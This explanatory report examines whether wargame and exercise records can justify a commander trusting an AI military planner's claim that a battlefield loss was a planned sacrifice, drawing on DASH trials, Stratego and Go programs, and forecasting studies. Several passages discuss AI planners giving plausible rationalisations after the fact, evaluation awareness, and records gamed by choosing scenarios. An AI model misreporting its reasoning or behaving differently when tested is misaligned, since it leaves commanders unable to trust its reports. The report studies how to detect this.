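# Can wargame and exercise records justify trusting an AI military planner's intended sacrifices?

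## What is an intended-sacrifice claim, and why look to wargames to back it?

An AI planner is an AI system that proposes or directs military courses of action. In US military usage, a course of action is any sequence of activities that a person or unit may follow. A headquarters staff normally drafts several, compares them and recommends one to the commander. Software has begun to do some of this work. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) says that language models show promise for drafting courses of action quickly and that wargaming software could help staffs compare them. It also notes that little research has fitted such tools to the step-by-step planning procedure that armies use.

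Some plans give something up on purpose. A commander may abandon a town to gain time, or offer ships as bait, as the Japanese navy did with its decoy carriers at Leyte Gulf in 1944. Such a plan involves an apparent setback, a loss that looks like failure to anyone who does not know the plan's later steps. The payoff is the later gain that is meant to make up for the loss. An intended-sacrifice claim is the planner's statement that it planned an apparent setback to make a larger gain possible. When an AI planner makes this claim halfway through a battle, the commander needs some reason to believe it. One proposed reason is a record of wargames and exercises in which the planner predicted its own apparent setbacks and then recovered from them.

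### Wargames, exercises and umpires

A wargame is a simulated conflict, on a table or a computer, in which the players' decisions affect the outcome and no real forces move. An exercise is a rehearsal with real forces or staffs against a stand-in enemy. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, makes a similar distinction based on whether actual forces and equipment move. According to Caffrey's *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (2000), an exercise with a thinking opponent is usually also a wargame. The US Air Force's Red Flag qualifies because it has an aggressor force, but a drill in moving units does not. A thinking opponent matters a good deal for testing sacrifices, because bait works only if an opponent decides to take it.

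NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* reserves the word "wargame" for games in which people make the decisions, and classes play by an automated system as computer-assisted analysis. This report uses the word more broadly to include automated play, because much of an AI planner's record would come from games it plays against people or other software. A count of "wargames" in such a record may therefore include games with no human players, which the handbook would not call wargames.

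Every wargame needs a way to decide what each move achieves. This is called adjudication, and it may rest on rules, software or umpires' judgement. In the game invented by the Prussian official Baron von Reisswitz in 1811, players gave their orders to an umpire, who looked up the likely casualties in a table and rolled dice for the exact number. Later Prussian officers found the tables slow and let experienced umpires rule from judgement. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes the modern versions: rigid adjudication follows fixed rules, free adjudication follows the umpire's judgement, and semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the umpire overrule them.

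The choice of adjudication method affects results. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games, held the dice rolls fixed, and had AI judges rule on the same actions twice. A judge changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes on the second run under semi-rigid adjudication, and 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. He also cites the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player because whoever resolves the moves controls what everyone else sees as reality. So if a sacrifice worked in a game, that means an adjudicator ruled that it worked.

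### A bridgehead lost on day 3

Suppose an army holds a bridgehead, a foothold on the enemy's side of a river. Its AI planner proposes a plan that leaves few troops there. On day 3 the enemy overruns the position, and the enemy's reserve starts moving towards the river. The planner reports that it intended the loss to draw the reserve forward, and that an armoured brigade coming from the north will cut the road behind the reserve by day 6. On day 4 the commander has one spare force. She can hold it back to support the brigade or send it across the river to retake the bridgehead.

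What can she see? Lost ground, casualties, and an enemy reserve on the move. All of this fits the planner's account. It also fits a plan that is simply failing, because an enemy who has just won a bridgehead by force has every reason to send his reserve forward and exploit the win. Write *S* for "the planner meant to lose the bridgehead", *F* for "the plan is failing", and *E* for everything visible on day 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

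$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(F\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid F)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the day-4 picture is under each story. If both stories make it about equally likely, the fraction is close to 1 and the commander knows little more than she did on day 1. The stories lead to different outcomes on day 6, when the road is either cut or open, but by then she has already used her spare force or kept it.

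A planner's statement that a loss was intended adds little if it first appears after the loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that the commander starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance the loss was intended. A planner that really had such a plan would say so 95 per cent of the time. A planner whose plan had collapsed might well say the same thing 80 per cent of the time, since it is the most reassuring account that fits the facts. Hearing the statement therefore raises the commander's estimate only to about 34 per cent. Now suppose that before day 1 the planner had lodged an advance prediction, meaning a dated forecast of the setback and its payoff, stored where the planner cannot change it. If a planner with such a plan would lodge that forecast 95 per cent of the time, and one without it only 5 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to about 89 per cent. The increase is larger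 mainly because a failing planner is much less likely to have produced the forecast than the later statement.

Philosophers of science have argued over this point for nearly two centuries, as a question of prediction versus accommodation (fitting a theory to facts already known). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 flips beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person about the hundredth flip. Maher explains that the chance of getting 99 predictions right by luck is one in 2<sup>99</sup>, so it is far more plausible that the second person has a reliable method, while reciting known results is no evidence of one.

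Karl Popper distrusted theories that their defenders could adjust after the fact to explain anything. He called a conjecture ad hoc if someone introduced it to explain one difficulty and nobody could test it independently. His objection applies to "I meant to lose that", which a planner could say about any loss. The bridgehead claim is somewhat better because it specifies a place and a day, so what happens there on day 6 can refute it, but that would be two days after the commander needed to know.

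Some thinkers deny that a hypothesis gains support just from being proposed in advance, and they have a point. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes held that the date of a hypothesis makes no difference in itself, and that hypotheses proposed in advance look stronger because there are usually other grounds for them. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks whether a hypothesis would probably have failed the test if it were false, whatever the order of events. On her view, evidence can still support an explanation built after the loss. If orders from day 1 show the planner moving the bridging equipment out of the bridgehead and parking the northern brigade beside the right road, they support the claim that the loss was intended, because they would be odd in a plan to hold the position. A bare statement on day 4 that the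 loss was intended doesn't provide such support, because a failing planner would make the same statement.

### Competence and candour

The commander has to believe two separate things. The first is that the planner is competent, meaning that the sacrifice will get the brigade to the road by day 6. The second is that the planner is candid, meaning that it really did plan the loss.

An AI planner is "candid" if its statement matches the process that produced the plan. The term need not imply an inner life, and a planner can fail to be candid without any intent to deceive. In the essay *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025), a US Army War College professor and a serving officer, warn that an AI system may give a plausible explanation after the fact that bears little resemblance to the computation behind its recommendation.

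A planner can have either quality without the other. It may lose the bridgehead through misjudgement, replan well overnight, and still trap the reserve on day 6. That planner was competent, or at least good at recovering, but its claim to have intended the loss was false. Another planner may be candid about having intended the loss from the start, yet the men in the bridgehead die for nothing because the enemy commander keeps his reserve where it is.

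Whether the planner intended a sacrifice matters, as well as whether it is competent enough to trap the reserve. On day 4, a cut-off that the planner prepared a week ago and one that it must now improvise have different chances of success, and the commander is relying on the chances of the prepared one when she decides whether to commit her spare force. Over the longer term, she normally treats losses as a sign that a plan is going wrong, and she can no longer do that if the planner calls every loss intended.

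*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026), a philosophical study of opaque military AI, places this distinction within a broader account of trust. Wood draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people deciding whether to trust someone consider up to four qualities, namely capability, reliability, sincerity and ethics. The first two make up performance trust and the last two moral trust. Wood argues that an opaque system could earn trust as capable, reliable and even ethical if it worked as intended across a great many test conditions and held back whenever targets were unclear. His example doesn't test sincerity, which an intended-sacrifice claim depends on. Recording the planner's predictions before play and comparing them with what then happens is an attempt to test it.

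### The argument from an exercise record

An exercise record is the full list of a planner's games and exercises, with its advance predictions and the results. The idea of relying on such a record comes from how soldiers already trust each other. Hill and Blair give the example of the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when Ulysses S. Grant proposed to leave his supply lines and march deep into enemy territory. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried out his part because he knew and trusted Grant, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect AI systems to propose plans that look just as wrong to experienced officers. They want trust to rest on calibration and experience, since nobody will be able to verify the systems' explanations quickly. They propose cross-checking independently built AI systems against each other, much as artillery crews compare separately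 calculated firing data. An exercise record would add a history with the particular planner, like the one Sherman had with Grant.

Armies have relied on games in a similar way before. Caffrey describes how Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, took his war-college students to a real invasion corridor and had them agree on a plan of defence, which they played out on a map against a team of equal strength. The next day the local garrison marched a few hundred men over the route to check the timings, and Prussia then kept the plan as its actual plan for that corridor. Moltke was testing a single plan, whereas an exercise record has to justify trust in a planner, including for sacrifices that nobody has ever played through. *The Paradox of Predictivism* (Barnes 2008) supplies the missing step by arguing that a successful prediction is evidence of the general credibility of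 whoever made it. Barnes imagines a self-proclaimed psychic who makes a long, precise list of forecasts about a stranger's life, all of which come true. The stranger would then have reason to take her next forecast seriously.

Much of the appeal of wargames is that they can be repeated many times, while wars are rare and few commanders will see a planned sacrifice more than once. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) recommends wargames as a safe place to fail, usually at fairly low cost. It also quotes Admiral Nimitz's remark that officers had re-enacted the Pacific war so often at the US Naval War College that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. Repeating a game costs least, though, when software replaces the human players.

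The alternatives also look poor. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* reports that at a US Army War College conference, one expert said the proof that an AI system's plan is the best available may be too large for any human to check. Another participant asked when officers should give up and "hit the I-believe button". Refusing to trust the system is also risky if the enemy trusts his machines. A good record seems to offer a third choice, and people under pressure could easily turn to it. In a fictional scene by Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, a colleague tells a duty officer with a minute to decide on lethal fire that the system "was almost always right during training events".

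Spelled out, the argument needs four premises to reach the conclusion that the commander may believe the planner on day 4.

1. The planner foresaw its setbacks and their payoffs. An entry in the record might read "bridgehead lost on day 3, enemy reserve cut off by day 6", with a date before play began. Both halves count. Anyone can foresee that a weak garrison will fall, and the hard part is the reserve.

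2. Neither luck nor gaming could have produced the record. A planner that lodges enough forecasts will get some right, just as a study that checks enough possible correlations will find a few by chance. Umpires can also hand out success. When Kaiser Wilhelm II joined the Prussian staff rides, Caffrey writes, every officer wanted to be on his team, and his side always won.

3. The games resembled war in the respects that the sacrifice depends on. They need not resemble it in every respect. The bridgehead plan needs an enemy who commits his reserve when he sees an opening, a road that the brigade can reach in time, and troops who keep fighting after a visible defeat. Sherman, by then at the head of the US Army, blocked an early American wargame over that last point, objecting that it treated soldiers as blocks of wood when real men feel fear and respond to leadership. Burns, DellaVolpe and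 colleagues, in *War Gamers' Handbook*, put the difficulty of their craft in tying data from an artificial game to a real commander's problem.

4. The planner will behave in war as it did in the games. This concerns the planner and not the battlefield, so even a perfect replica of the war would leave it open. The developer may have changed the system since its last exercise. The planner may also have some degree of evaluation awareness, the ability of an AI system to tell that it is being tested, and its statements about its own losses may be accurate in games and less so elsewhere. Transfer, the degree to which performance in wargames and exercises carries over to combat, depends on this premise as much as on the realism of the games.

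## What have AI planners been tested on so far?

Most published trials of AI planners have measured how fast the software drafts plans or how highly experts rate the written plans. In a few, an AI has played one side of a game against people or other software. No published trial seems to have logged an AI planner's predictions of its own setbacks before they happened, so the exercise records required for the argument do not yet exist, at least in public.

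### Plans rated on paper

The best-known numbers come from the US Air Force's DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), short experiments in Las Vegas in which military crews try software companies' planning tools on simulated problems. At DASH-3, in September 2025, six company teams and one in-house team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. The Air Force judged whether each proposed course of action was "viable and tactically valid". The best tool's plans passed 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the human plans. People took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*,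 the software could do it in under a minute, and the Air Force put the speed gain at up to 90 per cent.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several reasons why trained officers failed half the time. The organisers deliberately picked problems outside the crews' normal training and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews also normally work with real performance data on classified networks, but DASH-3 used unclassified stand-ins. The people and the software both received about 20 pages of briefing, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics, and the people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure.

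Developers at the company behind the 97 per cent score had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages so that their tool could process them. In a war, somebody would have to do the same with reports arriving every hour. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in his team's model for producing an executable plan.

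The headline comparison also sets the best of several tools against human performance in general, which favours the tools by an unknown amount. The bigger problem for judging sacrifices is that experts rate the plan before the enemy has done anything. An expert reading the bridgehead plan could confirm that the armoured brigade has the fuel to reach the road by day 6, but could say much less about whether the enemy commander will send his reserve to the river. The expert might even mark the plan down for leaving a weak garrison exposed. Companies that tune their tools for high ratings would then be training them to avoid sacrifices altogether.

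The organisers of these experiments introduced the setbacks themselves. The DASH simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. A later Air Force capstone event added stronger threats, bad weather, closed air bases and shortages of aircraft and weapons while crews tried out tools for replanning missions (DefenseScoop, 2025). Doing well under these conditions shows skill at recovering from losses but not foresight, because the planner had no part in choosing them.

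In the earlier DASH-2 experiment, two companies each used such software to produce more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on a par with people's, according to the US Department of War. At some 300 plans per problem, a planner's output probably includes a version of almost any setback that later happens, so a forecast should count only if it belongs to the plan the commander adopted. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. A rating of one version of a tool may therefore be a poor guide to the next version.

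Checking that many plans is also a problem. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that tools in an earlier DASH trial made subtle errors, which take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Even so, a lieutenant quoted by Henley arrived at DASH-3 as a sceptic and said her trust in the system increased after she found some of the outputs to be "about 80% solutions". She was judging first drafts that she could correct, whereas a commander on day 4 can no longer correct the plan because the garrison is already gone.

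A more recent DASH experiment came closer to the choices that a sacrifice involves. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the experiment focused on game theory and on ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Software compared the crews' runs with and without the companies' tools, but Henley reports no scores.

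Most other claims are about saving staff time. Small Wars Journal describes a trial that compared 14 students doing mission analysis (working out what an order requires) by the usual methods with two students using AI agents. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* presents COA-GPT, a tool for generating and comparing options, as a way to make planners faster. Soldiers used it at a large exercise in California. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, repeats a claim that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster with AI agents, at equal or better quality. That figure deserves little weight, because the digest credits the test to an unnamed research organisation and goes on to promote an e-book by Scale AI, which supplies planning software to the US military. Even if all these savings are real,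 they matter to an intended sacrifice only indirectly, by giving staff more time to question the plan.

### Staffs that planned with an AI

On 18 July 2025 Wilcox and Metcalf described how a team at the US Army War College used Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network, in a game. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had learned in previous experiments, but the team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan it produced looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players based their thinking on it. About thirty minutes into play they realised that the plan was flawed. One of them deferred to it anyway, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing course.

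That player was in a similar position to the commander on day 4. The plan was visibly going wrong, but the player still gave more weight to the machine's approval than to what was happening in the game. Donovan's output had not described the shortage as an intended sacrifice. If it had, the team might well have waited longer.

The game also shows how a record can lead readers to credit the wrong party. The team apparently escaped defeat because people noticed the flaw and adjusted. A log that kept only the final result would make this look like a successful sacrifice, because in both cases the plan runs into trouble and then recovers. To distinguish them, the log would have to show who changed the plan and when.

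In another exercise that month, Army strategists on a basic course drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The AI never mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought the students should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that such models cannot reason about unprecedented situations. One exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the students hadn't mentioned Taiwan either, and Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games anecdotal. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and has been replaced by far more capable models, so a current system might well have identified the resource limits. There is less reason to think that people now defer to AI less readily.

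Some recent wargames have kept the kind of log that an exercise record would need. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) describes a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 participants played six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time, and physics-based models helped with adjudication. A new platform, WarMatrix, captured key decisions and the evidence behind them so that analysts could trace how the game unfolded. The platform used AI to speed up the analysis, but the article reports no score for any AI planner. A log that already stores dated decisions could presumably store dated forecasts too.

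Working out afterwards which decisions mattered is harder. The US Naval War College tried AI tools for this in Global 21, a game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Analysts fed game data into a system called MAGE, kept its findings separate from their own, and compared the two. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk warn in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that AI tools can have difficulty identifying the operational significance of individual player decisions, or separating important developments from background noise. Scoring a sacrifice means connecting a position lost on one day with a gain several days later, so people would probably have to do much of that work for now.

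### AI as a player

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, on 28 November 2025. In the first of three phases, AI ran a complete wargame without people. In the second, it explained rules to human players and helped with adjudication. In the third, the staff repeated the second phase with the rules in a more structured format. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) gives no figures, but reports that the AI-only game had strong narrative coherence and "critical procedural failures", and that the structured rules significantly improved compliance.

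A system that can keep a narrative coherent while breaking the game's rules could presumably also produce a smooth explanation of how a lost bridgehead fits the plan. That makes its claims about intended sacrifices harder to trust. If the same system helps adjudicate the game, its mistakes about the rules could also decide whether the sacrifice works.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game run that same month by George Mason University's National Security Institute, in which 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Over five turns, the AI had to weigh Russian priorities, the influence of various institutions and the risk of escalation, and produce a single national decision.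 A gamemaster checked its moves only for obvious errors. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged how plausible its behaviour had been.

The AI was a difficult opponent for the attachés. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. The attachés split over whether to press on or hold back. The AI also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian gas when Russia does not sell gas to Poland. The experts found the AI calmer and more rational than the Kremlin.

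Wolfe's criticisms of the AI's reasoning matter more for sacrifices. The AI was consistent in its tactics, but the outcome it was working towards was often unclear. For example, it once proposed an Arctic environmental conference that had no apparent connection to any Russian goal. In its written rationales, it tended to describe what a move accomplished and seldom explained why it had preferred that move to the alternatives. Some participants also felt that it kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. If an AI like this had lost a ship in the second turn, nobody could have said whether the loss served its purpose, because it had not recorded one.

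The instructions were partly at fault, because the organisers had asked for a rationale of two or three sentences and had not asked for rejected options. Wolfe recommends fixing a strategic objective at the start, keeping it visible to the gamemaster, and having the AI record each turn which alternatives it rejected and why. That would come close to an advance prediction, but it would still lack dates for the expected loss and the expected benefit.

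Games between machines are cheaper and produce win rates, though these can be hard to interpret. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, includes results for an AI agent that played 13 wargame scenarios against a Chinese platform's demonstration opponents. Averaged over the scenarios, it won about 22 per cent of its games against red and about 59 per cent against blue. In one scenario it won every game against blue and none against red. The agent's side evidently mattered a great deal, so anyone could get a flattering record by choosing the scenarios.

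*IFPV* (2026) describes a system that is better suited to testing bait. Language models write a plan, and a simulator plays it out against an opponent that takes countermeasures in real time. The simulator represents movement, weapon range, the randomness of hits and how fire suppresses troops. A bridgehead plan could fail there because the enemy reserve stayed put, which could never happen in a paper rating. But the enemy is a model that the system's designers built, and a planner could learn which bait works on that particular model.

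Human opponents are harder to learn in this way, which makes the US Marine Corps's "Mindgame" tournament an attractive test. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and contractors will play online against an AI from the company Strategy Robot, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The Marine Corps says the AI follows no script, anticipates its opponents' actions and adapts during the game. According to Marine Corps University, the tournament's software, Command: Professional Edition, simulates engagements from the end of the Second World War onwards, mostly at the tactical and operational levels. Play was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results had appeared by 5 December.

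Of all these trials, Mindgame should give the best evidence of how an AI fares against opponents who think for themselves and want to win. It would not be surprising if the AI did well, since software already beats the best human players at Stratego, a board game of hidden pieces. But a win rate cannot show whether the AI sacrificed a destroyer on the second day as bait or lost it by mistake. After each game, a language model helps the human players review their decisions. Harper's report mentions no plan to have the AI record its expectations beforehand, though that would seem easy to add to a four-month tournament.

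Human opponents may become rarer in such games. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis division, said on 30 November 2026 that it plans to use the same AI tools for both the American side and the enemy. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, also quotes him as saying that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate". An enemy that runs on the planner's own software may take bait for reasons that no foreign general would share. Bait also depends on the enemy misreading what he sees, which is hard to test without the fog of war.

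### Targeting in the Iran campaign

AI has also been used in a real war. During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report these figures in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* and add that nobody can say how many of the system's identifications were correct. In the latest public test, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the lack of newer figures to the Pentagon's weak capacity for independent testing.

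This campaign's targeting record would not show that AI planning works in combat, even if every identification had been right. Whether a building is a missile store doesn't depend on what the enemy decides next, but the bridgehead plan depends almost entirely on that. A system could identify thousands of targets correctly without ever having to forecast a loss on its own side or state what that loss was for.

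### Forecasts logged before the move

The nearest thing to a log of advance predictions comes from a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action and stated its confidence in that forecast. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could adjust its forecast after seeing the other's move.

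The design shows that logging forecasts inside a wargame is practical. The models forecast only the opponent's next step, but an organiser could also have them forecast their own losses and payoffs by adding one question per turn.

There might have been little to score, however. The models could choose anything from total surrender to nuclear launch, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. At most they reduced the level of violence. Political concessions differ from military sacrifices, but the result suggests that a planner could build up a long record of games without ever choosing to sacrifice anything.

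Payne also found that results depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. Each model played only 12 games, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a commander who had seen only the open-ended games would have chosen the wrong model for when time is short, as it is on day 4.

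Outside the military, researchers have asked AI agents to predict their own results, and the agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded on only 22 per cent of tasks. If AI planners are similarly overconfident, their sacrifices will pay off less often than they predict. The agents' estimates before starting a task also tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of finished work, although the difference was not always significant. This is consistent with the case for recording a planner's forecast before play begins and giving less weight to its account afterwards.

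More practice at forecasting may not correct the optimism. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote algorithms and predicted a range for each one's score. Across five versions of the experiment, the scores fell inside the range only 32 to 61 per cent of the time, and in four of the five, most of the misses were worse than predicted. The agents could learn from a record of their past predictions, yet their forecasts did not improve during a run. They were also predicting how their own code would perform, with no enemy trying to make the forecast fail.

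## What do sacrifices by game-playing AI show?

Board games are the best place to find out whether an AI intended a loss. The rules are fixed and public, so whether a sacrifice worked doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Researchers can have the program play on from an earlier position as often as they like. Many of the strongest programs also estimate their chance of winning at every move, and researchers can log the estimates made before a loss. No military trial of an AI planner seems to have offered all three advantages together.

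*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains how KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, estimates its chance of winning. One output of its neural network proposes moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo learns by playing a vast number of games against itself (self-play), and training adjusts the estimate to match who went on to win. During a game, KataGo explores possible continuations and uses the estimates to decide which move to play. The estimate in the log therefore helped to choose the move, unlike an explanation made up afterwards.

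### Three patterns in the log

Take a chess program that gives up a rook, with invented figures. Before the move, the two sides have equal material and the program puts its chance of winning at 62 per cent, ignoring draws. It expects the opponent to take the rook four times out of five. It rates its chances at 60 per cent if he takes it and 70 per cent if he declines. These figures fit together:

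$$0.8\times 0.60+0.2\times 0.70=0.62$$

The estimate before the sacrifice is the average of the estimates that could follow it, weighted by how likely each one is. Any coherent set of probabilities has this property. If $V_t$ is the estimate after move $t$ and $H_t$ is everything that has happened up to then, the rule is

$$E[V_{t+1}\mid H_t]=V_t$$

A program's estimate should not rise or fall in a predictable way. It already includes any loss the program has calculated, so it should hardly change when the rook is captured.

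The log can then show three patterns:

| Moment | Planned | Blunder | Rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program gives up the rook | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| After the opponent takes it | 60% | 24% | 24% |
| After the opponent's next move, which the program expected | 61% | 22% | 58% |

In a planned sacrifice, the program's estimate of its winning chances holds steady when it loses material. In a blunder, the estimate falls because the program had not predicted the capture or what the capture led to. In a rationalisation, the estimate also falls at first, but it recovers later without any new information. Suppose that after losing a rook, the program gives one reply by the opponent a 90 per cent probability, and puts its own chances at 22 per cent if the opponent plays that move and 42 per cent otherwise. Its overall estimate is then 24 per cent, which should slip to 22 when the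 opponent plays the expected move. In a rationalisation, it might jump to 58 instead.

The estimate may have jumped because the program has limited time to look ahead. Searching from one move later, it could see one move further and may have found a good continuation it had missed. Researchers can test this by returning to the position just after the capture and giving the program more time. If the estimate rises to about 58 per cent, the sacrifice was sound, but the program made it without having found the reason. If it stays near 24, the later estimate is the one to distrust. In either case, the program did not plan the sacrifice, even if it went on to win.

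A steady estimate of a program's winning chances doesn't prove that it planned a sacrifice either. A program that is far ahead can lose a rook with little effect on its chances, because the margin of victory doesn't matter. Researchers can test whether the sacrifice helped by rerunning the position with it forbidden. Suppose the program rates its chances at 62 per cent after giving up the rook. If the best move that keeps the rook rates only 51 per cent, the sacrifice added 11 percentage points. If that move also rates 62 per cent, the sacrifice gained nothing.

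One game shows very little about how well a program judges its sacrifices. A program with accurate estimates that gives up a rook at a 60 per cent chance of winning should still lose four such games in ten. A fair check therefore compares the program's stated chances with how often it won, over many sacrifices.

### Giving up pieces to find the enemy

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. Stratego is closer to the bridgehead because players hide information from each other. Each tries to capture the enemy's Flag, but both arrange their 40 pieces in secret, and a piece normally reveals its rank only in battle. A player can therefore give up a piece to learn where the enemy's strongest pieces are, much as an army may attack a position to make the defenders show themselves.

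*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a game between DeepMind's DeepNash and a human expert. DeepNash lost a Major and a Colonel early on, among other pieces, while its opponent kept every piece of those ranks and above. In exchange, DeepNash had located the opponent's two highest pieces, the Marshal and General, as well as a Colonel and two Majors. It estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent despite being well behind in material, and it won.

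DeepNash made its 70 per cent estimate before the game ended, but DeepMind's account doesn't give its estimate from before the losses. If that was also about 70 per cent, the log would be consistent with a planned sacrifice. If it was 85 per cent, the losses were a setback and the program was making the best of its position. The researchers also chose this game as an illustration, and a single win is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate, since a program with a true chance of 50 per cent would win half the time.

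The explanation of what the sacrifice was for also came from the researchers. DeepNash did not search ahead or build an explicit model of the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned which moves tend to win and how good a position is. Such a program need not represent the idea that finding the Marshal is worth losing a Major. The log could show that DeepNash expected to win after losing the Major, but not that it lost the Major in order to find the Marshal. The commander on day 4 is relying on the second kind of claim, about the purpose of a loss.

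*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a stronger Stratego program with more evidence to examine. Its training cost less than 8,000 dollars, compared with an estimated three million or more for DeepNash. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, earned 100 dollars for each win, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. The researchers published all 20 games and plotted the program's estimated chance of winning throughout each one, so anyone can check the estimate at the time a piece was lost.

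To choose a move, Ataraxos first draws guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces from a second network trained to make them. It then plays the candidate moves forward under those guesses, playing both sides, and averages the estimated value of the positions it reaches. It shifts its usual move probabilities towards the candidates that did well and picks a move at random from the adjusted probabilities. In the match, it ran 1,000 playouts per move, each up to 40 turns deep, in a little over a second.

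This makes a sacrifice harder to check than in chess. Because the program picks its moves partly at random, the same position may produce a sacrifice in one replay and a quiet move in another, so researchers have to look at the move probabilities as well as the move played. They also have to judge the sacrifice by what the program could have known. If Ataraxos loses a Major by attacking an unknown piece that turns out to be the Marshal, whether the attack was wise depends on all the places the Marshal might have been, not just on where the finished game shows it was.

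The estimates also assume that both sides will play like Ataraxos, so they should start at around 50 per cent. Against Niemeijer, the program scored 85 per cent, counting draws as half a win. On average, the estimate must have risen by about 35 points during a game because he played less well than it assumed. The rule that an estimate should not rise on average holds only when the opponent plays as the estimate assumes. If the estimate rises after a loss, someone has to check whether the opponent made a mistake before calling the rise rationalisation.

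Planning against oneself can also go badly wrong. Ataraxos's search normally includes a penalty for straying too far from the program's usual play. When Sokota and colleagues removed that penalty, the program's rating on the Elo scale, which chess also uses, fell from 2218 to 1733, far below the 2095 it scored with no search. The search had relied on quirks in the program's own play that other opponents did not share. The US Air Force's plan to use the same AI tools for both sides of its games carries the same risk.

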